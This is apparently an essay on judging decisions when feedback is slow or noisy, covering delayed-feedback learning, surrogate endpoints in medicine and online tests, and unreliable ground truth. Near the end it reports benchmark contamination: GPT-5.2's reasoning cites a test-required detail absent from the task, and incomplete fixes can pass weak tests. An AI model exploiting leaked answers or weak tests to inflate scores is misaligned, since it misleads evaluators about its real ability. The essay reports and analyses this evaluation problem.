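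Joulani and colleagues proved this multiplication unavoidable only for cases where the learner eventually sees what every option would have earned. According to a later paper, *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025), delay instead adds a separate term to the regret in both settings, but the adversarial term grows with the number of decisions. *Lipschitz Bandits with Arbitrary Feedback Delays* (2026) puts the adversarial penalty at roughly the square root of the delays summed over all decisions. In the example, that sum is 10,000 × 100, or a million, so the penalty is again about 1,000. The main difference between the settings is therefore that the loss from delay eventually stops growing if the odds stay fixed, but may not if conditions keep changing.

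These results depend on the number of pending decisions, not on calendar time. An online service that makes 1,000 decisions an hour and waits one hour for each outcome has ten times as many pending decisions as the committee. Partial information can reduce the loss, as in *Impatient Bandits* (2025), whose main application has a 60-day delay.

The theory also depends on assumptions that are often false. *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* (2026) finds that the loss added by delay is proportional to the largest average delay of any option, but only if the delay is independent of the loss. Patches don't meet this condition, because their failures appear sooner than their successes can be confirmed.

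Joulani and colleagues also assume that each outcome comes with a record of which decision it belongs to. But a company's profits this year may reflect several years of hiring, pricing and training. *Effect of Delays on Complexity of Organizational Learning* finds in computational experiments that the complexity of learning in such cases grows exponentially with the delay. For example, if a manager picks one of three strategies each month and profits depend on the last ten choices, any of 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of choices could precede a single month's result.

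A learner can also misjudge how long the delay is. Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman simulated four learning rules on a simple resource allocation problem. All four reliably found the best allocation when the delay was short or its length was estimated correctly, but a wrong estimate slowed learning significantly.

In *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies*, Rahmandad and Gary (2020) had members of the public and experienced managers run a simulated service firm. Longer delays pushed both groups towards strategies with quick returns, even when those strategies were worse. Delay and uncertainty also led participants to stick with the strategy they first favoured. The managers were more confident in their initial beliefs, and did worse than the other participants when those beliefs didn't fit the task.

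### How long a track record takes

Suppose someone wants to know whether a decision-maker is right 95% of the time or only 90%. They accept a 5% chance of crediting a 90% decision-maker with being better than that, and want an 80% chance of recognizing a 95% decision-maker. The standard formula for the number of resolved decisions is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.842 × √(0.95 × 0.05)) / 0.05]² ≈ 183.

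Here 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for 5% and 80%. The time needed is n divided by the rate of decisions, plus the delay before the last outcome appears.

| Rate of decisions | Feedback delay | Time to 183 outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 a year | 5 years | about 14 years |
| 20 a year | same day | about 9 years |
| 200 a year | 5 years | about 6 years |
| 20 a day | 90 days | about 14 weeks |
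| 20 a day | same day | about 10 days |

In the slowest case, most of the time is spent accumulating decisions, which would take nine years even if outcomes appeared immediately. Several hospitals or agencies could pool their decisions to go faster, but a complete record would still take at least five years. The calculation assumes that accuracy stays constant and that each decision is an independent test.

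An AI model is unlikely to stay in use for 14 years, since developers often replace their models within a year or so. After one year, the committee's model would have made 20 decisions, none with a resolved outcome. By the time the first outcome was resolved, the committee might be using the model's fourth or fifth successor.

### What a successor can inherit

Engineers who replace safety systems face a similar problem. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, ask what engineers can infer from an old system's record about a new one that people believe to be at least as good. Regulators already use arguments of this kind. One US approval route requires the maker of a medical device to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. French railway law requires a changed system to be at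 least as safe as it was before.

Suppose the old system is known to fail with probability p each time someone uses it, and an assessor has confidence c that the new system is no worse. In the worst case, a new system that is no worse fails with probability exactly p, and one that is worse fails every time. The expected failure rate is then at most

cp + (1 − c) = 1 − (1 − p)c.

If the old model was wrong 5% of the time and the assessor is 90% confident that the new one is as good, the bound is 14.5%. Most of this comes from the assessor's 10% doubt, so a longer record for the old model would barely help.

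A little direct evidence about the new model helps much more. With the same method, 20 correct decisions in a row would lower the bound to about 5.2%, because a model that nearly always fails could not have produced them. Even a model that is right 95% of the time would get 20 in a row right only about a third of the time. Collecting this evidence takes a day if the model makes 20 decisions a day with same-day outcomes, but six years if it makes 20 a year and outcomes take five years to appear. By then the new model will probably be out of use too.

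Littlewood and colleagues show that it is too optimistic to assume the new system is only as reliable as the old one and start from the old system's odds when testing it, even if the new system is certain to be better. Suppose the old system's failure rate is equally likely to be 0 or 50%, and the new one's is equally likely to be 0 or 5%. After the new system passes ten tests, someone using the old odds would almost rule out the 50% rate and expect a failure rate of 0.05%. But a system that fails 5% of the time often passes ten tests, so the right estimate for the new system is about 1.9%.

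The old cases may be more useful than the old model's score, because a user could test the new model on past decisions with known outcomes instead of waiting for new outcomes. This works only if the known outcomes weren't in the new model's training data, the cases still resemble current ones, and the records show what would have followed from the new model's choices.

### A model that puts a price on waiting

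Catalini and colleagues build feedback delay into an economic model of AI. They write the cost for a human to verify a task as

c_H = w × t_fb / S,

where w is the expert's wage, t_fb is the feedback delay and S is the stock of relevant human experience. A task is affordable to verify if c_H is less than B, the most that anyone is willing to pay for verification. It is cheap to automate if the cost of having an AI do it, c_A, is less than the human wage. The two tests divide tasks into four zones.

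| | Affordable to verify (c_H < B) | Too expensive to verify (c_H ≥ B) |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate (c_A < w)** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Expensive to automate (c_A ≥ w)** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

The runaway risk zone is the dangerous one because firms have a reason to use AI there without checking its work. Catalini and colleagues expect the zone to grow because more computing power makes automation cheaper, while people lose the routine work that used to give them the experience to check what AI produces.

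Catalini and colleagues define the measurability gap as the share of tasks that are cheap to automate minus the share that are affordable to verify. This gap can be zero even when many tasks are risky. Suppose that of ten tasks, three are both cheap to automate and affordable to verify, three are only cheap to automate, three are only affordable to verify, and one is neither. The gap is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, but the three tasks that are only cheap to automate, 30% of the total, are in the runaway risk zone. They acknowledge that this zone, rather than the net gap, drives the risk.

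They support this by observing that the first widely used AI products were for chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds. This fits the model, but it also fits Wei's explanation that AI learns most easily what is easy to verify. The paper doesn't estimate the formula from data.

The formula's main weakness is that it counts waiting as labour. Suppose an expert costs $100 an hour and S is 10. By the formula, an outcome that appears after six minutes costs $1 to verify, and one that appears after a year (8,760 hours) costs $87,600. But an employer checking a year-old hiring decision may need only two hours to read the performance reviews, at a cost of $200.

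Catalini and colleagues defend the formula by saying that delay represents the "duration of liability". A venture capital partner remains answerable for an investment until it succeeds or fails, even if the active checking takes little time. Bearing a risk for years is costly, but that cost should depend on how much the decision-maker could lose and how likely the loss is. The formula gives the same verification cost for a $1,000 loan and a $1 million loan if the expert and the delay are the same. If the larger loan has a larger verification budget, it even passes the test more easily.

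Verification cost would be clearer as the sum of two separate costs, the wage times the hours spent checking and a price for bearing the risk until the outcome appears. Catalini and colleagues conclude that most fields with long delays are economically unverifiable unless some easy check exists. With the costs separated, many decisions in these fields appear inexpensive to check, though only after a long wait. For example, a court can count missed appearances at little expense once the cases are over.

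The formula also assumes that expertise shortens the wait, because an experienced person can intuit or simulate the result. But an expert's guess is a forecast, and experience doesn't make five-year survival data arrive sooner. Checking whether the expert forecasts well requires the same slow outcomes. Rahmandad and Gary's experiment with managers suggests that experience can bring confidence without accuracy.

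Even within the model, more expertise may not make checking cheaper. Catalini and colleagues consider the case where wages rise faster than experience. If wages grow with experience to the power 1.5, an expert with four times the experience earns eight times as much, and the cost of verification doubles.

Their equation for how experience accumulates also leaves out feedback delay. It depends on time spent working, practising and studying, so a venture investor in the model gains expertise as quickly as a programmer, although the programmer may see thousands of outcomes before the investor sees one.

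## Early indicators used in place of slow outcomes

A surrogate is an early measurement that people use in place of a later outcome they care about. Using one avoids much of the wait, but the check is only as reliable as the link between the early measurement and the later outcome.

Drug regulators depend on surrogates. In 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) introduced accelerated approval, which lets it approve a drug for a serious condition if the drug improves a surrogate "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The manufacturer must then run a trial to confirm the benefit. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) reports that cancer drugs made up more than 80% of accelerated approvals between 2010 and 2020. Common surrogates for these drugs are the response rate (the share of patients whose tumours shrink) and progression-free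 survival (how long patients live without their cancer getting worse).

### Prentice's criterion

The standard definition of a good surrogate comes from the statistician Ross Prentice. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed that a measurement should count as a surrogate only if testing whether a treatment affects it is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true outcome. The working version of this criterion is that once someone knows the surrogate, knowing the treatment tells them nothing more about the outcome. If W is the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the outcome, then

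P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S).

Prentice wrote the criterion for outcomes measured as the time until an event, such as death. Let λ be the death rate at time t among patients still alive, S(t) the history of the surrogate up to then, and x the treatment. The criterion is that the death rate does not depend on the treatment once S(t) is known: λ(t; S(t), x) = λ(t; S(t)). Prentice also required the surrogate to carry some information about the death rate, because otherwise a treatment could change the surrogate without affecting survival.

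For tumour shrinkage, the criterion is met only if patients whose tumours responded the same way have the same death rate whichever drug they took. It fails if one drug has life-threatening side effects or acts on parts of the body away from the main tumour. It can also fail if the surrogate records only complete disappearance of the tumour and one drug produces more partial shrinkage than the other.

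Whether a surrogate is valid depends on the treatments being compared. Prentice suggests that blood pressure might work as a surrogate for heart disease when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Smoking habits might be a reasonable surrogate for lung cancer in a trial of anti-smoking education, but would be useless in a trial of a pill meant to prevent cancer in smokers.

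The criterion is demanding, and Molenberghs et al. (2002) note that it is not straightforward to verify. Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about finding surrogates that meet it, and cited the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial. Its intervention group improved on blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol relative to the control group, but the expected difference in deaths from heart disease did not appear.

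### Why correlation is not enough

A surrogate can correlate strongly with the outcome and still lead to the wrong conclusion about a treatment. Suppose tumours shrink in 20% of patients on the standard treatment and 50% of patients on a new drug. On the standard treatment, 60% of patients whose tumours shrink survive for two years, compared with 30% of the others. Two-year survival on the standard treatment is then 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 30% = 36%. If Prentice's criterion holds, two-year survival on the new drug is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 30% = 45%.

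If the new drug is also toxic and lowers survival by 12 percentage points whether or not the tumour shrinks, survival on the drug is 0.5 × 48% + 0.5 × 18% = 33%. This is lower than on the standard treatment, even though the new drug shrinks more tumours and patients whose tumours shrink are more likely to survive on either treatment. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox.

A surrogate can also mislead when the treatment works entirely through it. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (Chen, 2026) gives an example in which the surrogate is S = T + U and the outcome is Y = S + U. T is 1 for treated people and 0 for everyone else, and U is an unmeasured factor such as general health. In records of untreated people, S equals U, so Y is always twice S. An analyst using these records would expect a treatment that raises S by one point to raise Y by two. The treatment raises Y by only one, because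 it does not change U.

Hidden differences between people can give the long-term effect estimated from an early indicator the wrong sign. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes a change to a subscription service that greatly increases use among subscribers who were unlikely to leave and slightly reduces it among those who were likely to. Total use goes up, but more people cancel.

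### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The best-known failure of a surrogate involved drugs for irregular heartbeats. Heart attack survivors with frequent premature heartbeats are at higher risk of sudden death. Several drugs suppressed these beats, but nobody knew whether that saved lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this with encainide, flecainide and moricizine.

Patients could join if they had survived a heart attack and had at least six premature beats an hour, with mild symptoms or none. The investigators first gave each patient a study drug to see whether it suppressed the arrhythmia. According to the *Preliminary report* (1989), it did in 1,727 of 2,309 patients, or 75%. Only these 1,727 went on to the main trial, in which the investigators randomly assigned them to an active drug or a placebo. Neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking which.

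In April 1989, investigators in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial stopped the encainide and flecainide treatments because too many patients were dying. The final report by Echt and colleagues (1991) reports the deaths over an average of ten months of follow-up.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
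| Causes unrelated to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs caused roughly one extra death for every 21 patients who took them. Yet they had looked successful on the surrogate, since every patient in the comparison had already responded to a study drug. Other early signs gave no warning either. Echt and colleagues found no difference between the groups in fainting, heart failure or repeat heart attacks, and they could not explain how the drugs caused the deaths. The trial continued with moricizine, but investigators stopped that part early too, in August 1991, again because of excess deaths, according to Veeva's record of the study, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*.

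The case for the drugs rested on a real correlation and a plausible biological explanation. Within two years of starting to assign patients, a trial that measured deaths showed that the explanation was wrong.

### How cancer drugs fared after accelerated approval

The arrhythmia trial is one striking case. Accelerated approvals give a better idea of how often surrogates fail, because many of the drugs later went through confirmatory trials.

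Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, followed 46 approvals from 2013 to 2017, each for one use of a drug. After more than five years, 20 of these uses had been shown to help patients live longer or have better quality of life, 19 had not, and 7 were still awaiting results. Naci and colleagues looked at 90 approvals from 2012 to 2020 and counted only longer survival as a benefit. They found evidence of this benefit for 27 and none for 30, and the answer was unknown for the other 33.

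Among approvals with a known result, the success rate was 20 out of 39 (51%) in one study and 27 out of 57 (47%) in the other. The studies cover many of the same drugs, so their results are not independent. A trial can miss a small benefit, so some of the drugs without a demonstrated benefit may still help.

The missing results are probably worse than the known ones. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* finds that confirmatory trials finished sooner for drugs with more meaningful benefits. Naci and colleagues see the same pattern in breast cancer. The FDA's early approvals took an average of 16.3 months to reach full approval or withdrawal if the drug extended survival, and 36.4 months if it did not. If all 33 unknown cases in their sample failed, the success rate would be 30%.

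Sometimes the confirmatory trial relies on a surrogate as well. Liu and colleagues found that, of 48 approvals the FDA converted to regular approval, 19 rested on overall survival and 28 on progression-free survival or tumour response. The FDA converted the remaining one despite a negative trial. Regular approval is therefore a poor reference standard for whether a drug extends life.

Approving drugs early can still do a lot of good on average, even though a tumour response is weak evidence of whether any particular drug will extend life, so the FDA need not always wait. Naci and colleagues estimate that early access gave patients in Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, about 76,000 extra years of life. But three uses of drugs, for melanoma and lung cancer, accounted for 68% of the gain, and patients lost life-years in four of the 90 uses.

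### The surrogate index

A single early measurement often misses part of a treatment's effect. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several into a prediction of the long-term outcome. Their method needs two datasets. The first is an experiment that records who received the treatment, their early results and their background characteristics, but not the long-term outcome. The second is a set of older records with early results, background characteristics and long-term outcomes, but no information about the treatment. The method has three steps:

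1. Use the older records to predict the long-term outcome from the early results and background characteristics. This prediction is the surrogate index.
2. Calculate the index for everyone in the experiment.
3. Subtract the average index in the control group from the average in the treatment group. (If the treatment was not assigned purely at random, this step also adjusts for background characteristics.)

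For example, suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In older records, each extra maths point goes with a 0.5 percentage point higher chance of graduating, and each extra reading point with a 1 percentage point higher chance. The estimated effect of smaller classes on graduation is then 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 4 percentage points.

The estimate is right if three assumptions hold:

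- **Unconfoundedness:** among people with the same background characteristics, treatment is unrelated to how they would have fared with or without it. Random assignment guarantees this.
- **Surrogacy:** Prentice's criterion holds for the early results taken together, after accounting for background characteristics.
- **Comparability:** people with the same early results and characteristics have the same distribution of long-term outcomes in both datasets.

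Athey and colleagues prove that these assumptions cannot be tested jointly with the two datasets alone. They illustrate the risk with online advertising. If the older records come from informative adverts, people who click are more likely to buy. A clickbait advert attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product, so an index based only on clicks would overrate the advert. Adding time spent on the website to the index would reduce the error.

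#### The California job-training programme

Athey and colleagues tried the method on Greater Avenues to Independence (GAIN), a programme that helped welfare recipients in California find work. In a randomized trial in Riverside in the late 1980s, 4,405 people took part in the programme and 1,040 served as controls. Over nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points.

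Athey and colleagues tested whether early data could have predicted the long-term results from Riverside, which they set aside. They built the index from the records of 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, ignoring who had received the programme there. The index used early employment, earnings and welfare receipt. The table compares the index with a simpler approach, which assumes that the average effect so far will last.

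| Early data used | Average effect so far (percentage points) | Surrogate index (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 quarters | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 quarters | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 quarters | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 quarters | 8.5 | 6.4 |

With a year and a half of data, the index came within 0.3 points of the nine-year result, while the simple approach was off by 5.3 points. The programme's effect was large at first and then faded. The index allowed for this because it was estimated using data from the other sites on how well early employment predicts later employment.

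How much early data is enough is only clear in hindsight. An analyst who stopped after one quarter would have predicted an effect of 1.1 points. Athey and colleagues later tested the assumptions against the real long-term outcomes. Surrogacy failed badly with one quarter of data but looked fine with six. Comparability failed even with six quarters, because people in Riverside had slightly lower long-term employment than people elsewhere with the same early results. This may have done little damage, because a gap that is the same for everyone cancels out when the control group's average outcome is subtracted from the treatment group's.

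The estimate depends heavily on the assumptions. Without the surrogacy assumption, the six-quarter data are compatible with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 percentage points, and without the comparability assumption, with any effect from −7.6 to +19.4. Both ranges include zero, so dropping either assumption leaves it unclear whether the programme helped. Athey and colleagues therefore suggest building a public library of surrogate indices that researchers have checked against long-term results, so that evidence from many job-training programmes could support using an index for the next one.

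### Early indicators in online experiments

Online companies have much more of this evidence. They constantly run A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of a product, and sometimes continue a test long enough to see whether the early result holds up.

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examined tests of 1,098 alternative versions of Netflix's personalization algorithms. It used the first 14 days of data to predict the average result over 63 days, then compared decisions based on that prediction with decisions based on the actual 63-day result. The statistical conclusions matched about 95% of the time.

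The 95% agreement is less impressive given that about 79% of the 63-day results were not statistically significant, so always answering "no significant effect" would have matched 79% of them. The 95% may also be slightly too high. With the early data, 86.5% of results were not significant, so if both shares cover the same versions, the two methods agreed on at most 92.5% of them.

Of the versions Netflix would have launched based on the early data, 79% also had a significant positive effect over 63 days. Netflix would have launched 65% of the versions worth launching according to the 63-day results, and none that turned out to be significantly harmful. Zhang and colleagues argue that missing about a third of the good versions is acceptable because shorter tests leave time for more of them. Netflix would need 1/0.65 = 1.54 times as many tests to find the same number of improvements, and shortening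 tests from two months to two weeks could allow up to four times as many.

The test was fairly easy, though. The 63-day average includes the 14 days used to predict it, so some agreement is automatic. Two months is also short compared with how long people keep a subscription.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants thought early and long-run effects rarely have opposite signs. The size of an effect changes more often. A badge feature at Pinterest first raised daily use by 7%, but the increase later shrank to 2.5%. At the music service Pandora, the effect of changing the number of adverts could more than double between two months and one year.

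The reversals that do occur tend to involve particular kinds of changes, such as changes to content quality, aggressive ways of making money from games, and some pricing experiments. For example, Facebook switched off several quality rules for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. The rules against clickbait and pages full of adverts had the largest effects. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above the comparison group's by three months.

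Sigerson and colleagues caution that little systematic public evidence exists on how often reversals happen. Companies also tend to stop tests with very large effects early, so the remaining long tests are not a fair sample. The participants often found it hard to improve on the simplest indicator, the early value of the long-run measure itself, although some judged success by whether decisions agreed rather than by forecast accuracy. In other settings, raw early results can be a poor guide. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a targeting policy based directly on one to six months of revenue did not detectably beat existing practice, whereas a surrogate index closely matched the measured effect on 18-month revenue.

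#### Errors too small to notice

Chen compared seven statistical methods in simulations and on real data, and found that a surrogate index can be badly wrong and still pass a standard diagnostic test. In an experiment with 64,000 retail customers, the index was off by about 25%. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 7.2% of the time, but the test flagged a problem in 11% of the random splits of the data. The same kind of error was detectable in an advertising experiment with 14 million users, but a company with a smaller experiment could get a wrong estimate with a narrow confidence interval and no warning from the test.

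Chen recommends a more cautious method called prediction-powered inference when some long-term outcomes are already available. Its estimate is

effect among people with known outcomes + λ × (predicted effect for everyone − predicted effect for people with known outcomes),

where λ sets how much weight to give the predictions. Suppose the measured effect among people with known outcomes is 2.0 points, but the model predicts 3.0 for them and 3.2 for everyone. With λ = 1, the estimate is 2.0 + (3.2 − 3.0) = 2.2, so the model's overestimate mostly cancels out. The method needs the people with known outcomes to be like a random sample of everyone, and it can fail if the effect changes while people are still joining the experiment. It is also less reliable when the outcome is rare.

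### What a rating should record

A rating of how checkable a decision is should give credit for a surrogate only if there is evidence from past interventions of the same kind that changes in the surrogate predict changes in the outcome. A correlation across individuals is not enough. For example, an employer might find that employees with good ratings after three months usually have good ratings after two years. A new interview method could still raise three-month ratings without raising two-year ratings, because it might favour people who make a good first impression. The employer needs to know whether earlier changes to its hiring methods that raised three-month ratings also raised two-year ratings.

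The rating should record how many past interventions have both early and long-term results, how often early success lasted, and how many good options the early indicator missed.

| | Accelerated approval of cancer drugs | Netflix personalization tests |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 57 approvals with known survival results (Naci and colleagues) | 1,098 versions in 200 tests (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Early successes that held up | 47% | 79% |
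| Good options missed | Unknown, because the study covers only approved drugs | 35% |
| Long-term outcome | Longer survival | Average result over 63 days |

A small number of past cases can fail to reveal a serious risk. If 20 independent interventions have produced no reversals, the true reversal rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. With 200 such interventions, the upper limit falls to 1.5%.

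The rating should also record how much the new decision differs from the past ones. Sigerson and colleagues report broad agreement that a surrogate works well only within one class of experiments, so an index built from tests of notifications could be very misleading for a change to how a site ranks posts. Even within a class, an index can go out of date, or people can find ways to raise it without improving the outcome. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix compared possible launch rules using 123 past tests chosen for their resemblance to the future tests that the rule would guide.

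There is no standard measure of this distance, but some parts of it are easy to record, such as whether the new intervention works through the same mechanism, whether it affects similar people, and whether its early effect is within the range seen before. For cancer drugs, the type of cancer also matters, since *National Comprehensive Cancer Network Guideline Recommendations of Cancer Drugs With Accelerated Approval* notes that the link between surrogates and clinical outcomes varies substantially between cancers and their subtypes. A drug that closely resembles several whose tumour responses led to longer survival in the same cancer could reasonably get a higher rating than the 47% average suggests. The first drug of a new type should not get that higher rating, even if it shrinks many tumours.

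## When the ground truth itself is wrong or noisy

Even when a decision is checked against the real outcome rather than a surrogate, the record of that outcome can be wrong. Such errors limit how well any decider can score and sometimes give the worse of two deciders the higher score.

### What a faulty standard does to a score

Suppose a decision has only two possible answers, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. The decider is right with probability a and the standard with probability r. Their errors are independent, meaning that the decider does no worse on the cases that the standard gets wrong. The two agree if both are right, which has probability a·r, or if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − a)(1 − r). The measured agreement is therefore

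a·r + (1 − a)(1 − r).

If the standard is right 90% of the time (r = 0.9), a decider with 95% accuracy scores 0.855 + 0.005 = 86.0%, one with 99% accuracy scores 0.891 + 0.001 = 89.2%, and a perfect one scores 90%. Each extra point of accuracy adds only 2r − 1 = 0.8 points to the score, so the four-point difference between the first two deciders shrinks to 3.2 points. If the standard were right half the time, every decider would score 50%.

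A smaller difference takes more cases to detect. Suppose an evaluator wants an 80% chance of recognizing a decider that is right 99% of the time, and accepts a 5% chance of mistaking one that is right 95% of the time for a better one. That takes about 120 cases with a perfect standard and about 680 with one that is right 90% of the time.

The table shows what happens on average in 1,000 cases with the 90% standard.

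| | 95% decider | 99% decider |
|---|---|---|
| Decider right, standard wrong | 95 | 99 |
| Decider wrong, standard right | 45 | 9 |
| Total apparent errors | 140 | 108 |
| Both wrong, so the error goes unnoticed | 5 | 1 |

For a decider that is 99% accurate, 92% of the apparent errors are actually errors in the standard, compared with 68% for one that is 95% accurate. Apparent errors are therefore less informative about more accurate deciders.

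When there are many possible wrong answers, as in a calculation that ends in a long number, two independent errors almost never match. The agreement rate is then close to a·r, and a match is strong evidence that both answers are right.

### When the decider and the standard make the same mistakes

Errors are often not independent. If e is the share of cases in which the decider and the standard are both wrong, agreement on a yes-or-no question is

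a + r − 1 + 2e.

If a decider is right 95% of the time and is scored by its agreement with a standard that is right 90% of the time, it scores 85% when the two are never wrong together and 95% when the standard shares all of the decider's mistakes. A decider that copies every answer from the standard scores 100% although it is right only 90% of the time, while a perfect decider scores 90%.

Arrest records could easily be a misleading ground truth for pretrial release decisions. If police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, the same crime is more likely to lead to an arrest there. An AI system trained on arrest records would learn to rate defendants from those neighbourhoods as riskier, and new arrest records would seem to confirm those ratings.

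Collecting more cases does not correct for errors in the ground truth. With independent errors, the 95% decider's score settles at 86%, and more cases only narrow the margin of error, from about 7 percentage points with 100 cases to about 0.7 with 10,000. Getting more readings of each case does reduce random error. If three independent readers are each right 90% of the time, their majority verdict is right 97.2% of the time, and with five readers this rises to 99.1%. But if 5% of cases mislead every reader in the same way, the majority verdict cannot be right more than 95% of the time.

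### How much professionals disagree

In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) collect evidence of how differently professionals judge the same case. A noise audit measures this by giving several people identical cases and comparing their answers, so it can be done without knowing the right answer.

Wladawsky-Berger (2021) describes a 2015 audit in which 48 underwriters at a large insurance company set premiums for realistic case summaries. Executives expected two competent underwriters to differ by about 10%. The typical difference was 55% of the pair's average premium, so if the average was $10,000, one underwriter would charge $7,250 and the other $12,750. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* reports a median difference of 43% between claims adjusters.

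In a study of 208 US federal judges, the average sentence was seven years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by an average of four years on the same case, according to UBS's *Has this question inspired you?*, which quotes Kahneman. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, a summary of the book, puts the average difference at 3.5 years. Differences this large make a second judge's opinion a poor check on the first judge's sentence.

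A noise audit measures disagreement, and experts with the same bias can agree and all be wrong. But the amount of disagreement can help estimate accuracy. If two experts are each right with probability r on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability r² + (1 − r)². The experts who compared finished work for GDPval agreed 71% of the time. If each comparison had only two possible verdicts, this implies that each expert was right about 82% of the time, or less if they tended to make the same mistakes.

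### Supervisors' ratings as a check on hiring

Employers usually check hiring decisions against supervisors' ratings. Researchers measure how reliable these ratings are by correlating two supervisors' ratings of the same employees. The correlation is 1 if the supervisors agree perfectly and 0 if their ratings are unrelated.

For years the usual estimate of the interrater reliability of supervisors' performance ratings was 0.52, from *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings*. Salgado and Moscoso (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings*, point out that about three quarters of the people in that estimate's sample came from a single study. Using 224 samples, they estimate 0.61 for ratings collected by researchers and 0.45 for ratings that employers use for decisions such as pay and promotion. Supervisors may have goals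 besides accuracy when they rate staff for employers, such as motivating them or avoiding conflict. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) finds 0.57 for managers and 0.68 for other employees, and advises against using one average for all jobs.

A single supervisor's ratings are much more stable, correlating at 0.81 over time in the older analysis. Most of the error therefore seems to come from lasting differences in how supervisors see performance, so asking the same supervisor again would not remove it.

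Unreliable ratings make a good hiring method look worse than it is. Under the standard assumption that rating errors are random, the observed correlation is the true correlation times the square root of the ratings' reliability. A selection test that correlates 0.50 with real performance would correlate only 0.50 × √0.45 = 0.34 with employers' ratings that have a reliability of 0.45. Even a perfect test would reach 0.67.

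Averaging the ratings of k supervisors raises the reliability from ρ to kρ/(1 + (k − 1)ρ). Getting from 0.45 to 0.80 takes five supervisors, but few employees have that many who know their work well. The calculation also treats whatever supervisors agree on as real performance, so a shared bias, such as favouring talkative employees, makes the ratings look more reliable. Some researchers think correcting for unreliability in this way has little scientific or practical value.

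### Software tests that reject correct patches

Software tests also contain many errors, though they look like a much firmer standard than a supervisor's opinion. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems taken from real issues in open-source Python projects. For each problem, an AI model writes a patch without seeing the tests used to grade it. Three engineers independently reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

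OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct patch doesn't need. For example, one problem's tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the problem description, so a correct patch that uses another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests covered features missing from the description. One such problem's description mentions a single fault, but the tests come from a patch that fixed three.

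The flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. If none of them can be solved without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it is about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. OpenAI also found signs that models had seen some of the solutions during training, which would raise their scores without making them better at programming. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the task description left out, and linked it to a particular version of the software.

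OpenAI recommended switching to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken, although the best model had scored 80.3%. If both figures are right, that model passed at least a third of the broken tasks. One likely reason is that some tests are too weak. Human reviewers judged that an incomplete fix could pass the tests for 9.4% of the tasks.

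Patches can also pass the tests and still be unacceptable to the people who maintain the project. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three projects review 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know who had written each patch. On average, the models' merge rate was about 24 percentage points below their test score. Some rejected patches had poor style, while others failed to fix the problem or broke other code. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

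The maintainers' judgments were also noisy. When METR showed them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, they accepted only 68%. METR corrected for this by dividing the models' merge rates by 0.68, which narrowed the gap from 35 points to 24. This correction is right if maintainers never accept a bad patch and reject good patches equally often whoever wrote them. If they sometimes accept bad patches, the true gap is wider than 24 points.

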